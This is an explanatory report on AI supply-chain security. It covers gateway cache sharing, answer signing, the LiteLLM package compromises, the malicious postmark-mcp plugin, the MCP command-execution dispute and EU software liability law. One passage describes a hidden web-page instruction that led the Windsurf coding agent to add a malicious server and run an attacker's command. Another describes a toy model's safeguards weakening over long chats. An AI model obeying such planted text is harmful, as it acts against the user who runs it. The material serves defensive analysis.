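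The choice of key can also affect security. To save computing, model companies cache, or store, their work on the opening of a prompt and reuse it when the same opening arrives again. They normally keep each customer's cache separate. But OpenRouter by default sends its customers' requests under its own credentials, so they all look like one customer to the model company.

Fahey (2026), in *CacheProbe*, tested the effect in late 2025 with OpenAI and two model hosts, Groq and Fireworks. Through OpenRouter, all three reused one account's cache for another, at Groq every time and at OpenAI in 4.8% of requests. One customer could therefore learn that somebody else had recently sent a particular text. Fahey used random text and didn't recover a real customer's prompt, but warns that an attacker might. The sharing stopped when customers supplied their own keys through OpenRouter.

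This didn't require any dishonesty by OpenRouter or the model hosts. Fahey suggests that gateways should pass on an identifier for each user and that model companies should keep a separate cache for each. After Fahey reported the problem in November 2025, OpenRouter asked to see the code but didn't reply once it had access.

A customer's own key doesn't stop a gateway from reading or changing messages, because the traffic still passes through it.

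### Answers signed by the model company

One proposed remedy is for the model company to sign its answers. The company would attach to each answer a code that only it can produce, and the user's software would check the code against a public key. If a gateway changed the signed text, the check would fail. Luo and colleagues compare this to the signatures that email services use to show where a message came from.

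Their version signs only the parts of an answer that an agent executes, so it doesn't protect ordinary text. In a test on new-api, the gateway software that many relays use, it caught every altered answer, rejected no genuine ones, and added less than 0.02% to the response time.

*AEX* (Guan, 2026) proposes a broader signature that links the whole answer to the request the customer sent. It would reveal when a gateway had secretly added instructions, and a reseller couldn't use it to pass off another company's model as Claude. Gateways with a legitimate reason to make changes could add signed records of them.

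According to Guan, the signature shows that the model company vouched for this answer to this request. It doesn't prove that the answer is true, that the company added no hidden instructions of its own, or that it ran a particular version of the model. The gateway can also still read the messages. Wu and colleagues add that a signed answer doesn't prove that the bill is correct.

The model company has to adopt the scheme first, since nobody else can sign on its behalf. The makers of agents and other apps must then check the signatures and reject unsigned answers. Otherwise, a gateway could defeat the scheme by removing the signature. Gateways only have to leave the signatures intact. According to Liu and colleagues, no model company offered this kind of protection in April 2026.

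Model companies may hesitate to sign responses for commercial reasons, since a relay with real but unauthorised access to Claude could advertise Anthropic's signature as proof that it serves the real model. But signatures would also expose relays that substitute other models, and would protect customers of lawful gateways. The reported overhead is so low that the benefit to those customers should outweigh the help to unauthorised relays.

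Xie and colleagues built a gateway that handles messages inside a sealed area of the processor, which even the machine's owner can't read. The customer's software checks which code is running there before it sends anything, and that code can forward messages only to approved destinations. This protects privacy as well as accuracy, needs no help from the model company and adds about six milliseconds per request. The operator can still see the length and timing of messages. A dishonest relay operator won't install such a system, but a bank could require one when choosing a gateway.

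## A hijacked library and a dishonest plugin: LiteLLM and postmark-mcp

Attackers twice distributed malicious code through LiteLLM, a toolkit for calling many companies' models, in 2026. Both times they had stolen the means to publish new versions, and they used them to release a program that collects passwords and keys. In the 2025 case of the email plugin postmark-mcp, the plugin's own publisher stole from its users.

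A malicious router can read only the traffic that customers send through it, but a toolkit or plugin usually runs on the app maker's own computers and can often read everything else on them.

### The attack of March 24, 2026

The attack began with Trivy, a free program from Aqua Security that scans software for known flaws. Trend Micro traces it to late February, when an attacker exploited a badly configured process in Trivy's code repository and stole an access token. Aqua disclosed the theft on March 1 and began replacing its credentials, but not all at once, and it later acknowledged that the attackers might have seen the new ones. On March 19 a group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to change the code that Trivy's version labels pointed to. In one component, 76 of 77 labels now led to malicious code, so a project set to use an old, trusted version could receive the attackers'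 code instead.

LiteLLM ran Trivy as part of its security checks. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) name three mistakes that let attackers in through the scanner. LiteLLM's build process, which ran on the build service CircleCI, fetched Trivy without specifying a fixed version. All the steps of that process shared one environment. LiteLLM also kept long-lived publishing passwords in that environment, where the scanner could read them. One was a token for the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public site from which programmers download Python libraries.

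The route of the theft is less certain. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* places the theft on GitHub's build service rather than CircleCI. BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* cautions that nobody outside the company could confirm which machine leaked the token.

At 10:39 UTC on March 24 the attackers uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 to PyPI, followed soon afterwards by 1.82.8. They did not change the main source code on GitHub, so anyone who reviewed the code there would have found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) explains in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that the malicious code in 1.82.7 ran only when a program loaded LiteLLM. In 1.82.8 the attackers added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so a developer who installed the package but never used it was exposed too.

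According to the security advisory, reproduced in full in Schaumann's *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (2026), the malware collected server login keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and the machine's command history. It sent these to a web domain whose name looked like LiteLLM's own. It also installed a backdoor, disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", that fetched further instructions.

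The advisory credits Callum McMahon of FutureSearch with the discovery. A bug in the malware made a machine crash, and without the bug the theft might have continued for days or weeks, according to *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, an article from Mozilla.ai, which makes a competing library.

LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI's *Incident Report* gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, made up of 1 hour 19 minutes until the first report and another 1 hour 12 minutes until PyPI blocked the downloads. PyPI's figure is probably more reliable because PyPI did the blocking, and the download count supports it. The two versions had more than 119,000 downloads. At LiteLLM's usual rate of about 1,700 installs a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000, even if every install had fetched the newest release. LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted both versions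 by 16:00 UTC.

The number of victims is certainly lower than 119,000, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. But the download count still shows how many users were unprotected. PyPI calculates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installs at the time simply took the latest version.

### Keys to many models

A library like LiteLLM needs an API key for each model company its user buys from. An attacker who compromises it may get a firm's keys to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together, along with anything else stored on the machine. Stolen keys are easy to sell because relays need a steady supply of accounts that somebody else pays for.

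Many of the people exposed had never chosen to install LiteLLM. Software libraries use other libraries, and an installer fetches the whole chain automatically. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) warned that agent frameworks, MCP servers and other AI tools might have installed a malicious version without the user's knowledge. FutureSearch reported that this happened to McMahon when a plugin running inside the code editor Cursor installed LiteLLM on its own.

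The same notice included programs to search an organisation's build records for the two versions, because many firms didn't know whether they had installed them. Customers who ran LiteLLM's official Docker image, a package of the gateway with everything it needs, were safe because its build used fixed versions of its components and didn't take LiteLLM from PyPI.

Months later, in August, Ofonagoro (2026) reported in *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* that the malicious releases might have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations. The figure is an estimate of exposure, and thieves may not have used most of the credentials.

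The best-known victim is Mercor, a recruiting company that supplies experts to train other firms' AI models. Its contractors began suing in April over the loss of their personal data, and HR Dive counted at least four class actions in one California federal court. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre later counted at least seven. The material allegedly exposed includes recorded job interviews, facial data and screenshots of workers' computers. The claims include negligence and breach of an implied contract, according to SC Media's *Mercor subjected to several breach-related lawsuits*. One suit also names BerriAI, the company behind LiteLLM, and Delve, which had certified that BerriAI complied with certain industry standards.

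Whether Mercor was negligent depends partly on how it installed LiteLLM, and that information is not public. If it took the latest version automatically, it could point out that nearly half of all installs worked the same way. That defence is weak, because American courts have held since a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can be careless. The contractors are in a hard position either way, because they had no dealings with LiteLLM or Trivy and no way to check either.

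Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, but the damage to the business was limited. Dina (2026) reported in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* that by July Mercor was in talks to double its valuation to $20 billion.

### The repairs and the second compromise

LiteLLM's response in March was quick and mostly sensible. It paused releases, replaced its credentials, and hired Google's Mandiant unit to investigate and the security firm Veria Labs to check the code. Dholakia and Jaff promised separate environments for testing, scanning and publishing, so that a compromised scanner could no longer read the publishing passwords. Version 1.83.0, built on the new system, came out on March 30. The company also began paying outsiders who report serious flaws.

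Attackers successfully attacked LiteLLM again on October 21. Jensen and Wang (2026) give an unusually frank account in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*. In May somebody at LiteLLM had accidentally published the master key to an internal tool for running AI agents. The company noticed, removed the file and listed the key for cancellation, but never cancelled it. The tool held a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and had full permissions. On October 10 an attacker used the key to take that token, then used the token to steal two engineers' tokens.

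The attacker first tried to change the release system through the normal approval process and failed, because few people could approve such changes. The attacker then used the owner's token to switch the restrictions off. Publishing a release normally also required approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. Earlier that week the company had relaxed this rule to publish fixes faster, so any two engineers could approve a release, and the attacker had two engineers' tokens.

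LiteLLM's own system therefore built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0 at about 11:40 UTC. PyPI froze it at 13:23, and the Docker images were gone by 14:20. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, cites the security company Wiz's estimate of about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, somebody was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could reach. Martin also reports that Australian police have charged two alleged members of TeamPCP, the group linked to the March attack. The October attacker is unidentified.

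The March repairs fixed the weaknesses that the March attackers had used, but did little about a forgotten key or an owner's token with unlimited permissions. Cancelling one key in May would have blocked the route the attacker took. Cancelling forgotten keys is an ordinary duty of any firm that distributes code, and it takes almost no effort.

### postmark-mcp

Companies use the Postmark service to send emails such as receipts and password resets. In 2025 a developer unconnected with Postmark copied the code of its MCP server from GitHub and published it as postmark-mcp on npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages.

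The first fifteen versions of postmark-mcp worked as expected. Version 1.0.16, published in September 2025, added one line of code that secretly copied every outgoing email to an address the developer controlled. The security company Koi found it about a week later. The developer then removed the package from npm, but this did not affect copies that people had already installed.

Koi estimated that about 300 organisations were using the plugin and leaking 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It guessed how many downloads led to real use, and the package had only about 1,600 downloads in total, so the true figures could be much lower.

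The attack relied on the permission to send email that users had already given the plugin, so it needed no stolen password or flaw in anyone's software. The agent would have received the usual confirmation that the message had gone out. Postmark said it had nothing to do with the package, but the name suggested a connection. A company that publishes a plugin on GitHub would do well to publish it on npm too, if only to prevent a stranger from taking the name.

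### Who should prevent dangerous commands in MCP?

Everyone agrees on who was at fault in the postmark-mcp case. A dispute that began in April 2026 is harder to settle because it concerns an intended feature of MCP that many integrators (developers who build the protocol into their products) used unsafely.

Some MCP servers run on the same computer as the app that uses them. The app starts the server with a command from its settings, and the official MCP code library, which Anthropic wrote, runs whatever command the app passes to it. This is harmless when the computer's owner writes the settings, but some apps let their users add MCP servers through a web page. Anyone who can reach that page can then enter any command and take over the machine.

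OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists more than a dozen affected products, including LiteLLM. The worst cases, such as the agent-building tool LangFlow, didn't require a real login. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports that its researchers ran commands on six live platforms. The 200,000-server figure is their own estimate, and Patch Day Alert's *Anthropic's MCP gives every downstream app unauthenticated RCE* notes that nobody has verified the download count, which automated systems inflate.

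Anthropic declined to change the protocol and told the researchers that the behaviour was "expected", according to Tom's Hardware. OX adds that Anthropic called the design a secure default and considered checking the input the developer's job. But VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* reports that "expected" is the only word Anthropic has put on the record.

The makers of several other products, among them LangChain, NVIDIA and Cursor, also treated OX's findings as expected behaviour. OX received three kinds of reply: that the product exists to run code, that the library only carries messages and its users must secure their own apps, or that the code runs in a sealed environment where it can do little harm. The security company ARMO argues that starting an MCP server is no more dangerous than installing a package from npm, which also runs a stranger's code. On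 this view, a library that starts programs can't check whether a command came from the machine's owner or an intruder, because only the app has information about who is logged in.

OX objects to a design that relies on each of 200,000 developers to check their inputs. Its best evidence is that more than ten separate projects made the same mistake with the same function, probably because the function is too easy to misuse rather than because each developer was careless. Other researchers had reported versions of the problem in individual products since 2025, so by April 2026 the protocol's author could foresee more cases.

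LiteLLM took responsibility for fixing the flaw. *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026) describes a list of seven permitted programs, a second check just before the command runs, and a rule that only administrators may test new servers. The last change may matter most, because LiteLLM's list includes npx, and OX had already defeated similar lists in two other products, Flowise and Upsonic, by hiding a command in npx's options. Snyk's *Command Injection Affecting litellm package* (2026) marks a flaw in the same test pages as one that attackers have used.

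Both sides are partly right. The integrator must decide who may add a server, because nobody else can. The library's author should make the safe choice the default, for example by refusing unfamiliar commands unless the developer allows them. That would not stop a determined attacker, as the npx trick shows, but it would make developers consider whether to allow a command. A change in the official library also reaches everyone who updates.

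Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so it no longer governs the protocol alone. According to Akamai research summarised in SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026), the revision of July 28, 2026 removed some weaknesses and made a standard login method compulsory, but it places more responsibility on developers and operators. One new risk is that an attacker may alter session information, which apps now hold instead of the server. In *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, Kale (2026), who builds such systems, also sees enforcement moving from the protocol to the developer. Small integrators will find this hard, and some won't know that the responsibility has shifted to them.

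### Lessons from open-source security

Programmers had met most of these problems before AI toolkits existed. In December 2021, Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep records, was found to have a flaw that let attackers take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text. Volunteers maintained the library, and firms around the world spent weeks finding out which of their products contained it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan spent about two years winning the trust of an overworked maintainer of xz, a compression library found in most Linux systems, and then added a backdoor to it in 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor after noticing that remote logins had become about half a second slower.

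LiteLLM spread unseen through other packages, as Log4j did. The postmark-mcp case resembles xz, though the plugin's author needed much less patience. The usual defences also apply, but each stops only some attacks.

| Defence | LiteLLM, March 2026 | LiteLLM, October 2026 | postmark-mcp, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install a fixed version and check its fingerprint | Works | Works | Works for those who fixed a clean version |
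| Wait three days before installing a new release | Works | Works | Probably fails, since discovery took about a week |
| Trusted publishing | Blocks a stolen PyPI token, if the project allows no other way to publish | Fails, because the approved system published the malware | Fails, because the publisher was dishonest |
| Compare the package with the public source code | Works | Probably works | Works if compared with Postmark's own code |

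Fixing, or pinning, a version means the installer fetches the same release every time. PyPI recommends a lock file, which also records a digital fingerprint of each package so that nobody can swap the contents under the same version number. A version name alone isn't enough because it can be redirected, as Trivy's labels were. An integrator should pin and fingerprint every component, including tools it uses only for testing.

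The maintainer's counterpart is trusted publishing, in which PyPI accepts a release only from a particular automated process on a service such as GitHub. The process proves its identity with a credential that soon expires, so there is no permanent token for a poisoned scanner to steal. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* claims that this "eliminates the attack vector entirely". That is true of the route used in March, but in October the attacker controlled the approved process itself. A maintainer therefore also has to protect the accounts that can change the process, and should require a second person's approval that can't be faked with a stolen token, as LiteLLM did until the week of the attack.

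With a list of components, often called a software bill of materials, a firm can find out within minutes whether it has installed LiteLLM 1.82.7 anywhere, including inside another package. After Log4j, many firms needed weeks to answer that kind of question. The list doesn't stop an attack, but an app maker that sells to hospitals or banks owes them one, since they can't look inside the product.

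Disclosure of flaws also carries over, though AI has made it harder to time. Maintainers traditionally publish a fix and then tell everyone to install it. LiteLLM (2026) now assumes that attackers give each new release to an AI model, ask it what was fixed, and attack those who haven't updated. It therefore gave paying customers a critical fix on October 6 and didn't publish it until October 27. The flaw affected only installations with a paid licence, so the delay left no free users exposed.

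LiteLLM plans to make this arrangement permanent for the most severe flaws, which will be harder to justify when free users are also vulnerable. The company says it is looking for a way to include them, but it can't give a secret fix to everyone who downloads free code, because attackers download it too. Even with paying customers, the secrecy lasted a week longer than planned because LiteLLM struggled to reach them all and confirm they had installed the fix. Its engineers also had to build every release twice during those weeks, and the extra work may have contributed to the company's decision to relax its approval rule in the same period.

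Waiting a few days before installing new releases conflicts with all this. The delay would have protected users from all three malicious versions of LiteLLM, but it also leaves known flaws open for longer. PyPI suggests letting security fixes skip the wait, as some update tools already do. Waiting also works only if someone else checks the release first. PyPI relies on researchers to scan new packages, but in March it was users who had installed a malicious version who raised the alarm.

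### Where the comparison with open source fails

A developer can pin LiteLLM to an exact version but can't fully do the same with Claude or GPT. Some model companies offer dated versions, which helps, but the customer can't fingerprint a model on somebody else's servers. The company can also change the filters and instructions around the model, or retire the version.

One of LiteLLM's own failures illustrates how such a change can go unnoticed. In July 2026 many customers' bills for Claude on Amazon Bedrock doubled or tripled in less than a week, although every request succeeded and the answers were correct. LiteLLM traced the problem to a change in its own code that stopped Claude from reusing stored work. It had made this change after a poorly documented change in how new Claude models and Claude Code use certain messages. Customers noticed the problem because their bills rose, but they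 would have no such warning if a model became slightly more willing to give dangerous advice.

The second difference is that a language model can treat any text it reads as an instruction. OX showed that a web page with hidden instructions could make the AI in the code editor Windsurf add a malicious server to the editor's MCP settings. The editor then ran the attacker's command without asking the user. Log4j also acted on text that it should only have recorded, but its maintainers could remove the feature responsible. Nobody can remove a model's ability to follow instructions in text, because customers pay for that ability. Lists of components don't help either, since the dangerous text may be on a web page that the agent reads once.

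The Windsurf problem received a number in the public catalogue of software flaws, but the Kumma teddy bear's failures would fit that catalogue badly. The toy's safeguards weakened as a conversation went on, with no intruder and no faulty line of code that FoloToy could have replaced. The catalogue matches flaws to versions of software, so even a developer who checks it daily would not learn from it that a model becomes less careful after ten minutes. OpenAI's public statement about the weakness could help only a toymaker that happened to read it.

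Model companies should therefore notify customers about weakened safeguards the way software makers notify theirs about flaws, describing the conditions under which the safeguards weaken and suggesting a test. Intermediaries should repeat their own tests regularly, because an app can start behaving differently even when they have changed nothing.

### What unpaid maintainers owe

Many of these duties fall on people who give their work away. The common MIT licence, which covers most of LiteLLM's code, provides the software "as is", without a warranty of any kind. Defenders of volunteers reasonably argue that someone who publishes a useful program hasn't agreed to handle emergencies for banks. If publishing code brought a duty to maintain it, many volunteers would stop publishing, and banks would have less free code to build on. The xz case also suggests that pressure on a tired volunteer can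 be a security risk, because it makes them more likely to accept help from a stranger who may be malicious.

However, a licence is an arrangement between the author and whoever uses the code, so it doesn't settle what Mercor owes its contractors. Offering code "as is" also doesn't excuse deceit. The developer of postmark-mcp had no right to read other people's email, even though the plugin was free.

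The objection also doesn't apply to most of the firms here. LiteLLM has a chief executive, a director of security and paying customers, and Aqua Security is a company too. A business that offers free code to attract customers for a paid version benefits from every free user, so it is fair to say it owes them careful publishing and prompt warnings. EU law also sets deadlines for commercial software makers to report flaws that attackers are exploiting.

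It is fair to ask true volunteers only to be honest about what their code does, protect the account that publishes it, and say when they no longer maintain the project. The firms that earn money from the code should do the rest. They can pin versions, test updates and keep lists of components without asking the volunteers for anything, and they can pay for the repairs they need.

They can also pay for shared public services. Developers create some 700 to 800 new projects on PyPI every day, and the site depends on outside researchers and users to report malicious ones. Alpha-Omega, a fund that large technology companies support, pays for the two security specialists who worked with LiteLLM's maintainers in March. Any firm that installs software from PyPI relies on these people, whether or not it contributes money.

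## What EU software law asks of toolkit makers

An open-source licence contains little about what a toolkit's maker owes to strangers harmed by its code. Two EU laws, both dated October 23, 2024, create duties that a licence can't remove. The *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and hardware, and national authorities enforce them. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that anyone was careless. Both laws apply to toolkits as software, whether or not they count as AI.

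Both laws are only now taking effect. Under the Act, manufacturers have had to report attacks since September 11, 2026, and its main duties apply from December 11, 2027. The European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation* confirmed both dates in July 2026. The Directive covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

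### Which toolkits count as products

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to "products with digital elements", meaning software or hardware that people can be expected to connect to a device or network. This includes components supplied separately, so a library like LiteLLM can be a product in its own right. Most duties fall on the manufacturer, which is whoever markets the product under their own name, even free of charge.

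The Act covers only software supplied in the course of a commercial activity. A free open-source component meant for other firms' products is covered only if its original maker earns money from it. Regular releases don't make a project commercial, and neither does financial support from companies that use the code. People who only contribute code to others' projects have no duties. A site such as PyPI doesn't become a distributor just by hosting packages.

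A maker can earn money from free software indirectly, for example by using it to sell other services or by requiring users' personal data for reasons unrelated to security or compatibility. It is less clear whether paid support makes a project commercial. The Act's preamble lists support priced above cost as a possible sign of commercial activity, but the magazine Open Source For You reports that under the Commission's guidance, paid support doesn't automatically make a project commercial if the software stays freely available. The guidance isn't binding, so a company that depends on income from support contracts takes some risk in relying on it.

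The Act covers a hosted service only as part of a product. The product's manufacturer must have designed the service, or had it designed under the manufacturer's responsibility, and the product must need the service to perform one of its functions. A gateway that customers reach only through an API, with nothing to install, is therefore outside the Act. *Cyber Resilience Act* (Fermigier, 2026), an article for the French free-software site LinuxFr.org, summarizes the scope as covering software but not web services.

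If the gateway's operator also distributes a desktop app that can't work without the gateway, the gateway becomes part of that product. It doesn't become part of another firm's app that uses it, because that firm didn't design it. For the same reason, a model company's API isn't part of the apps its customers build. Medium-sized and large firms that provide cloud services have separate security duties under NIS2, the EU's directive on the cybersecurity of important organisations.

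The Act deals with security rather than the quality of a model's answers. It defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. Hidden text on a web page that makes a coding agent run an attacker's command would fit that definition. The definition would not cover the way the Kumma bear's answers became less careful in long conversations, although connected toys are among the products that will face stricter security checks.

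### A volunteer, a company and a hosted gateway

The Act also sets lighter duties for open-source software stewards, which are organisations that give sustained support to open-source software intended for commercial use and keep the project viable. Foundations and companies can be stewards, but individuals can't. The table classifies three typical cases.

| | Volunteer's free library | Company's open-source library with a paid edition | Purely hosted gateway |
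|---|---|---|---|
| Position under the Act | Outside | Manufacturer of the paid edition and, in the Commission's view, steward of the free one | Outside |
| Security duties from December 2027 | None | Full duties for the paid edition, lighter ones for the free edition | None, though NIS2 may apply |
| Reporting of attacks | Voluntary | Compulsory for the paid edition since September 2026 | Voluntary under this Act |
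| Possible fines under the Act | None | For the paid edition only | None |

A steward must have a written policy on secure development and on handling flaws, cooperate with the authorities, and report some attacks. It can't be fined, and it may not label the software it supports with the CE mark, the manufacturer's sign that a product meets EU rules. The foundation that now governs MCP is probably a steward of the protocol's official code library. Most open-source projects have no steward, according to heise online's *Cyber Resilience Act*.

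The company in the middle column has the least certain position. As Fermigier points out, the English text defines a steward as a legal person "other than a manufacturer", which seems to prevent one company from being both. The French text says "other than *the* manufacturer", so a company could be the steward of one product and the manufacturer of another. The Commission's guidance goes further and allows a company to be the steward of one edition of a piece of software and the manufacturer of another edition. All the language versions have equal force, and a court could reject the guidance.

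However the law is read, the company can't neglect the free edition in practice. If the paid edition contains the free code, as it usually does, the company has to fix flaws in that code for its paying customers.

### Duties towards components and their maintainers

From December 2027, a manufacturer must assess its product's security risks, keep a list of components, and deal with flaws throughout a support period that is normally at least five years. It must also exercise due diligence on third-party components, including free ones that the Act does not cover. The preamble suggests looking for a CE mark, reviewing the component's history of security updates, searching public databases of known flaws, and running further tests.

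The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 could have passed the first three checks. LiteLLM issued updates often, and a new backdoor isn't in any database during its first hour. Only the fourth check, further tests, might have caught them. Under the Act, the amount of checking depends on the risk, so a library that holds a firm's keys to several model companies deserves far more attention than one that formats dates.

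A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must tell whoever makes or maintains that component, fix the flaw in its own product, and share the code for any fix it writes. This should help unpaid maintainers, who often receive reports of flaws without an offer of help. An industry coalition feared that firms would have to send their fixes in a prescribed format. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance* says the Commission responded by allowing established disclosure methods.

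The Act also bears on the dispute over dangerous commands in MCP, because a manufacturer must handle flaws in every component of its product. A company whose app lets strangers start programs through MCP would have to fix the app, even if the library's author calls the behaviour expected. The steward of a free library has no matching duty to change it, so the law puts most of the work on integrators.

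### A compromised release, hour by hour

Suppose a company sells a paid edition of its open-source gateway library. At 11:48 UTC on Tuesday, December 1, 2026, one of its engineers discovers that attackers have published releases of both editions that contain a password-stealing program.

The Act has separate reporting requirements for flaws that attackers are exploiting and for severe incidents. This is a severe incident because it introduced malicious code into the product and its users' systems. It counts as one even if the company hasn't identified a flaw in its own code.

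| Deadline | What the company must file |
|---|---|
| Wednesday, December 2, 11:48 UTC | An early warning that says whether it suspects a malicious act and, where applicable, lists the EU countries where it knows the product is available |
| Friday, December 4, 11:48 UTC | A fuller notification with the nature of the incident, a first assessment, the measures taken and what users can do |
| Monday, January 4, 2027 | A final report on the severity, impact and likely cause, and on the measures taken and still under way |

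The first two deadlines run from discovery. The third, for the final report, is one month after the company submits the fuller notification, so the date in the table applies only if the company files that notification on December 4.

If the attackers also exploited a flaw in the library itself, the other reporting track applies as well. Its first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due 14 days after a fix becomes available. If the company published a clean version on December 1, the final report would be due by December 15.

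The company reports through a single website run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Markovic reported in September that the site is live (*ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*, 2026). One submission reaches ENISA, the company's national incident response team, and the teams in other countries where the product is available (ENISA, *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities*, 2026). A company with no base in the EU reports to the country where its authorised representative is. If it has no representative, importer or distributor in the EU, it reports to the country with the most users.

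According to Fermigier, when the site opened, staff had to type each report by hand into about twenty fields and could not attach files. That is tolerable for one report, but a firm with many affected products would have to repeat much of the work during an emergency.

Other companies may have to report the same attack. An app maker that shipped the bad release inside its own product is also a manufacturer, and its 24-hour deadline starts when it learns of the problem. A company that only ran the library on its servers to provide a hosted gateway has no duty under this Act, though NIS2 or the GDPR may require a report. A customer or volunteer who notices the attack first can report it voluntarily, and the national team must then inform the manufacturer without undue delay.

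If the attackers had changed only the free edition, the Commission's view is that the company would be acting as a steward. It would have to report the attack if it affected the systems the company provides for developing the library, such as its build service. It is uncertain when that duty begins, because the Act gives an early start date to the article on manufacturers' reports but not to the article that extends reporting to stewards. A steward could argue that it has until December 2027, although ENISA's factsheet already lists stewards among those who must report.

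The manufacturer must also tell affected users, and where appropriate all users, about the attack and any steps they need to take to protect themselves. The Act sets no deadline in hours for this warning, although users need it more urgently than the authorities do, because stolen keys work until their owners cancel them. If the manufacturer is slow, the national team may warn users itself.

The most serious breaches of the Act carry fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour deadline. The article on fines applies only from December 2027, so until then no manufacturer can be fined under the Act for a late report.

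### What the Product Liability Directive changes

The Directive replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product. It counts software as a product whether people install it or use it online, and its preamble treats software developers, including providers of AI systems, as manufacturers. The Directive therefore covers a purely hosted gateway, which the Cyber Resilience Act does not.

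Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the destruction or corruption of data they don't use for work. Financial loss alone isn't enough. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves the losses caused by its AI agent to the customer. A firm that sells an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. A leak of personal data, like the one at Mercor, or discrimination by a hiring tool isn't enough by itself either, so victims have to rely on other laws.

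A component's manufacturer is liable if a defect in the component makes the whole product defective. Components include digital services that the product needs in order to work. These would normally include a hosted model, even though the same model does not count as part of the app under the Cyber Resilience Act.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. As under the Act, payment does not have to be money. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024), a chart from an association of privacy professionals, notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data sometimes counts as commercial.

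The exemption protects the volunteer but not a company that uses the volunteer's code. If a photo app includes a free library with a flaw that deletes a family's pictures, the app maker is liable as if it had written the library. It can't use the library's "as is" licence to pass the claim on.

Small commercial suppliers also get some protection. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component can agree not to recover compensation from that company. The agreement doesn't affect the injured person's rights, which no contract can limit.

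National parliaments have to turn the Directive into their own law by December 9, 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Germany has done so. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new German rules cover apps, other software and AI systems from that date, and let consumers claim for lost data. A claimant in another member state has to check whether that state has done the same, because an individual can't normally enforce an EU directive against a private company. If a country is late, its courts can still interpret existing law in light of the Directive, but that gives a claimant much less certainty.

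An app released in 2025, before the start date, begins under the old rules but can come under the new ones later, because the Directive's preamble treats a substantially modified product as newly supplied when the change is made. Switching to a very different model might count as a substantial modification, but a routine bug fix would not.

### Suing over a model's answer

Suppose a company launches a recipe app in Germany in January 2027. The app accesses a hosted model through a volunteer's free library. A user asks how long garlic keeps in oil at room temperature, and the app says several weeks. The user follows the advice and is hospitalised with botulism, a form of food poisoning.

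The user can sue the app maker, which sold the product under its own name, and can also sue the model company if the model itself was defective. If both are liable, the user can claim the full amount from either. The volunteer is exempt. If the app maker has no base in the EU, the user may be able to sue its importer or its authorised representative there.

The user doesn't have to prove carelessness, but does have to prove the injury, a defect and a causal link between them. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court considers, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product. For example, people can be expected to follow the instructions in a recipe app. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes that a court also considers the product's ability to keep learning after its release.

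The app maker's best defence may be that the answer was only information, which the preamble says is not a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, under the old Directive, that a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The tip told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The user could reply that the claim concerns the software that produced the advice, which its maker could have tested and restricted. It would also be odd for the Directive to cover AI systems but exclude the main thing many of them do. The user's argument seems stronger, but the Directive doesn't settle the point.

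Proving a defect is also difficult, because a model may answer the same question correctly the next time. Under the Directive, if the user presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendants to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. That might include the app's system prompt, its records of the conversation, and both companies' safety tests.

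The court must also presume a defect in certain situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

None of these three presumptions fits the recipe app easily, unless its maker refuses to cooperate. A fluent, confident answer doesn't look like an obvious malfunction. A fourth presumption is more useful to the user. It applies if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The user then need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the defendants can try to prove otherwise.

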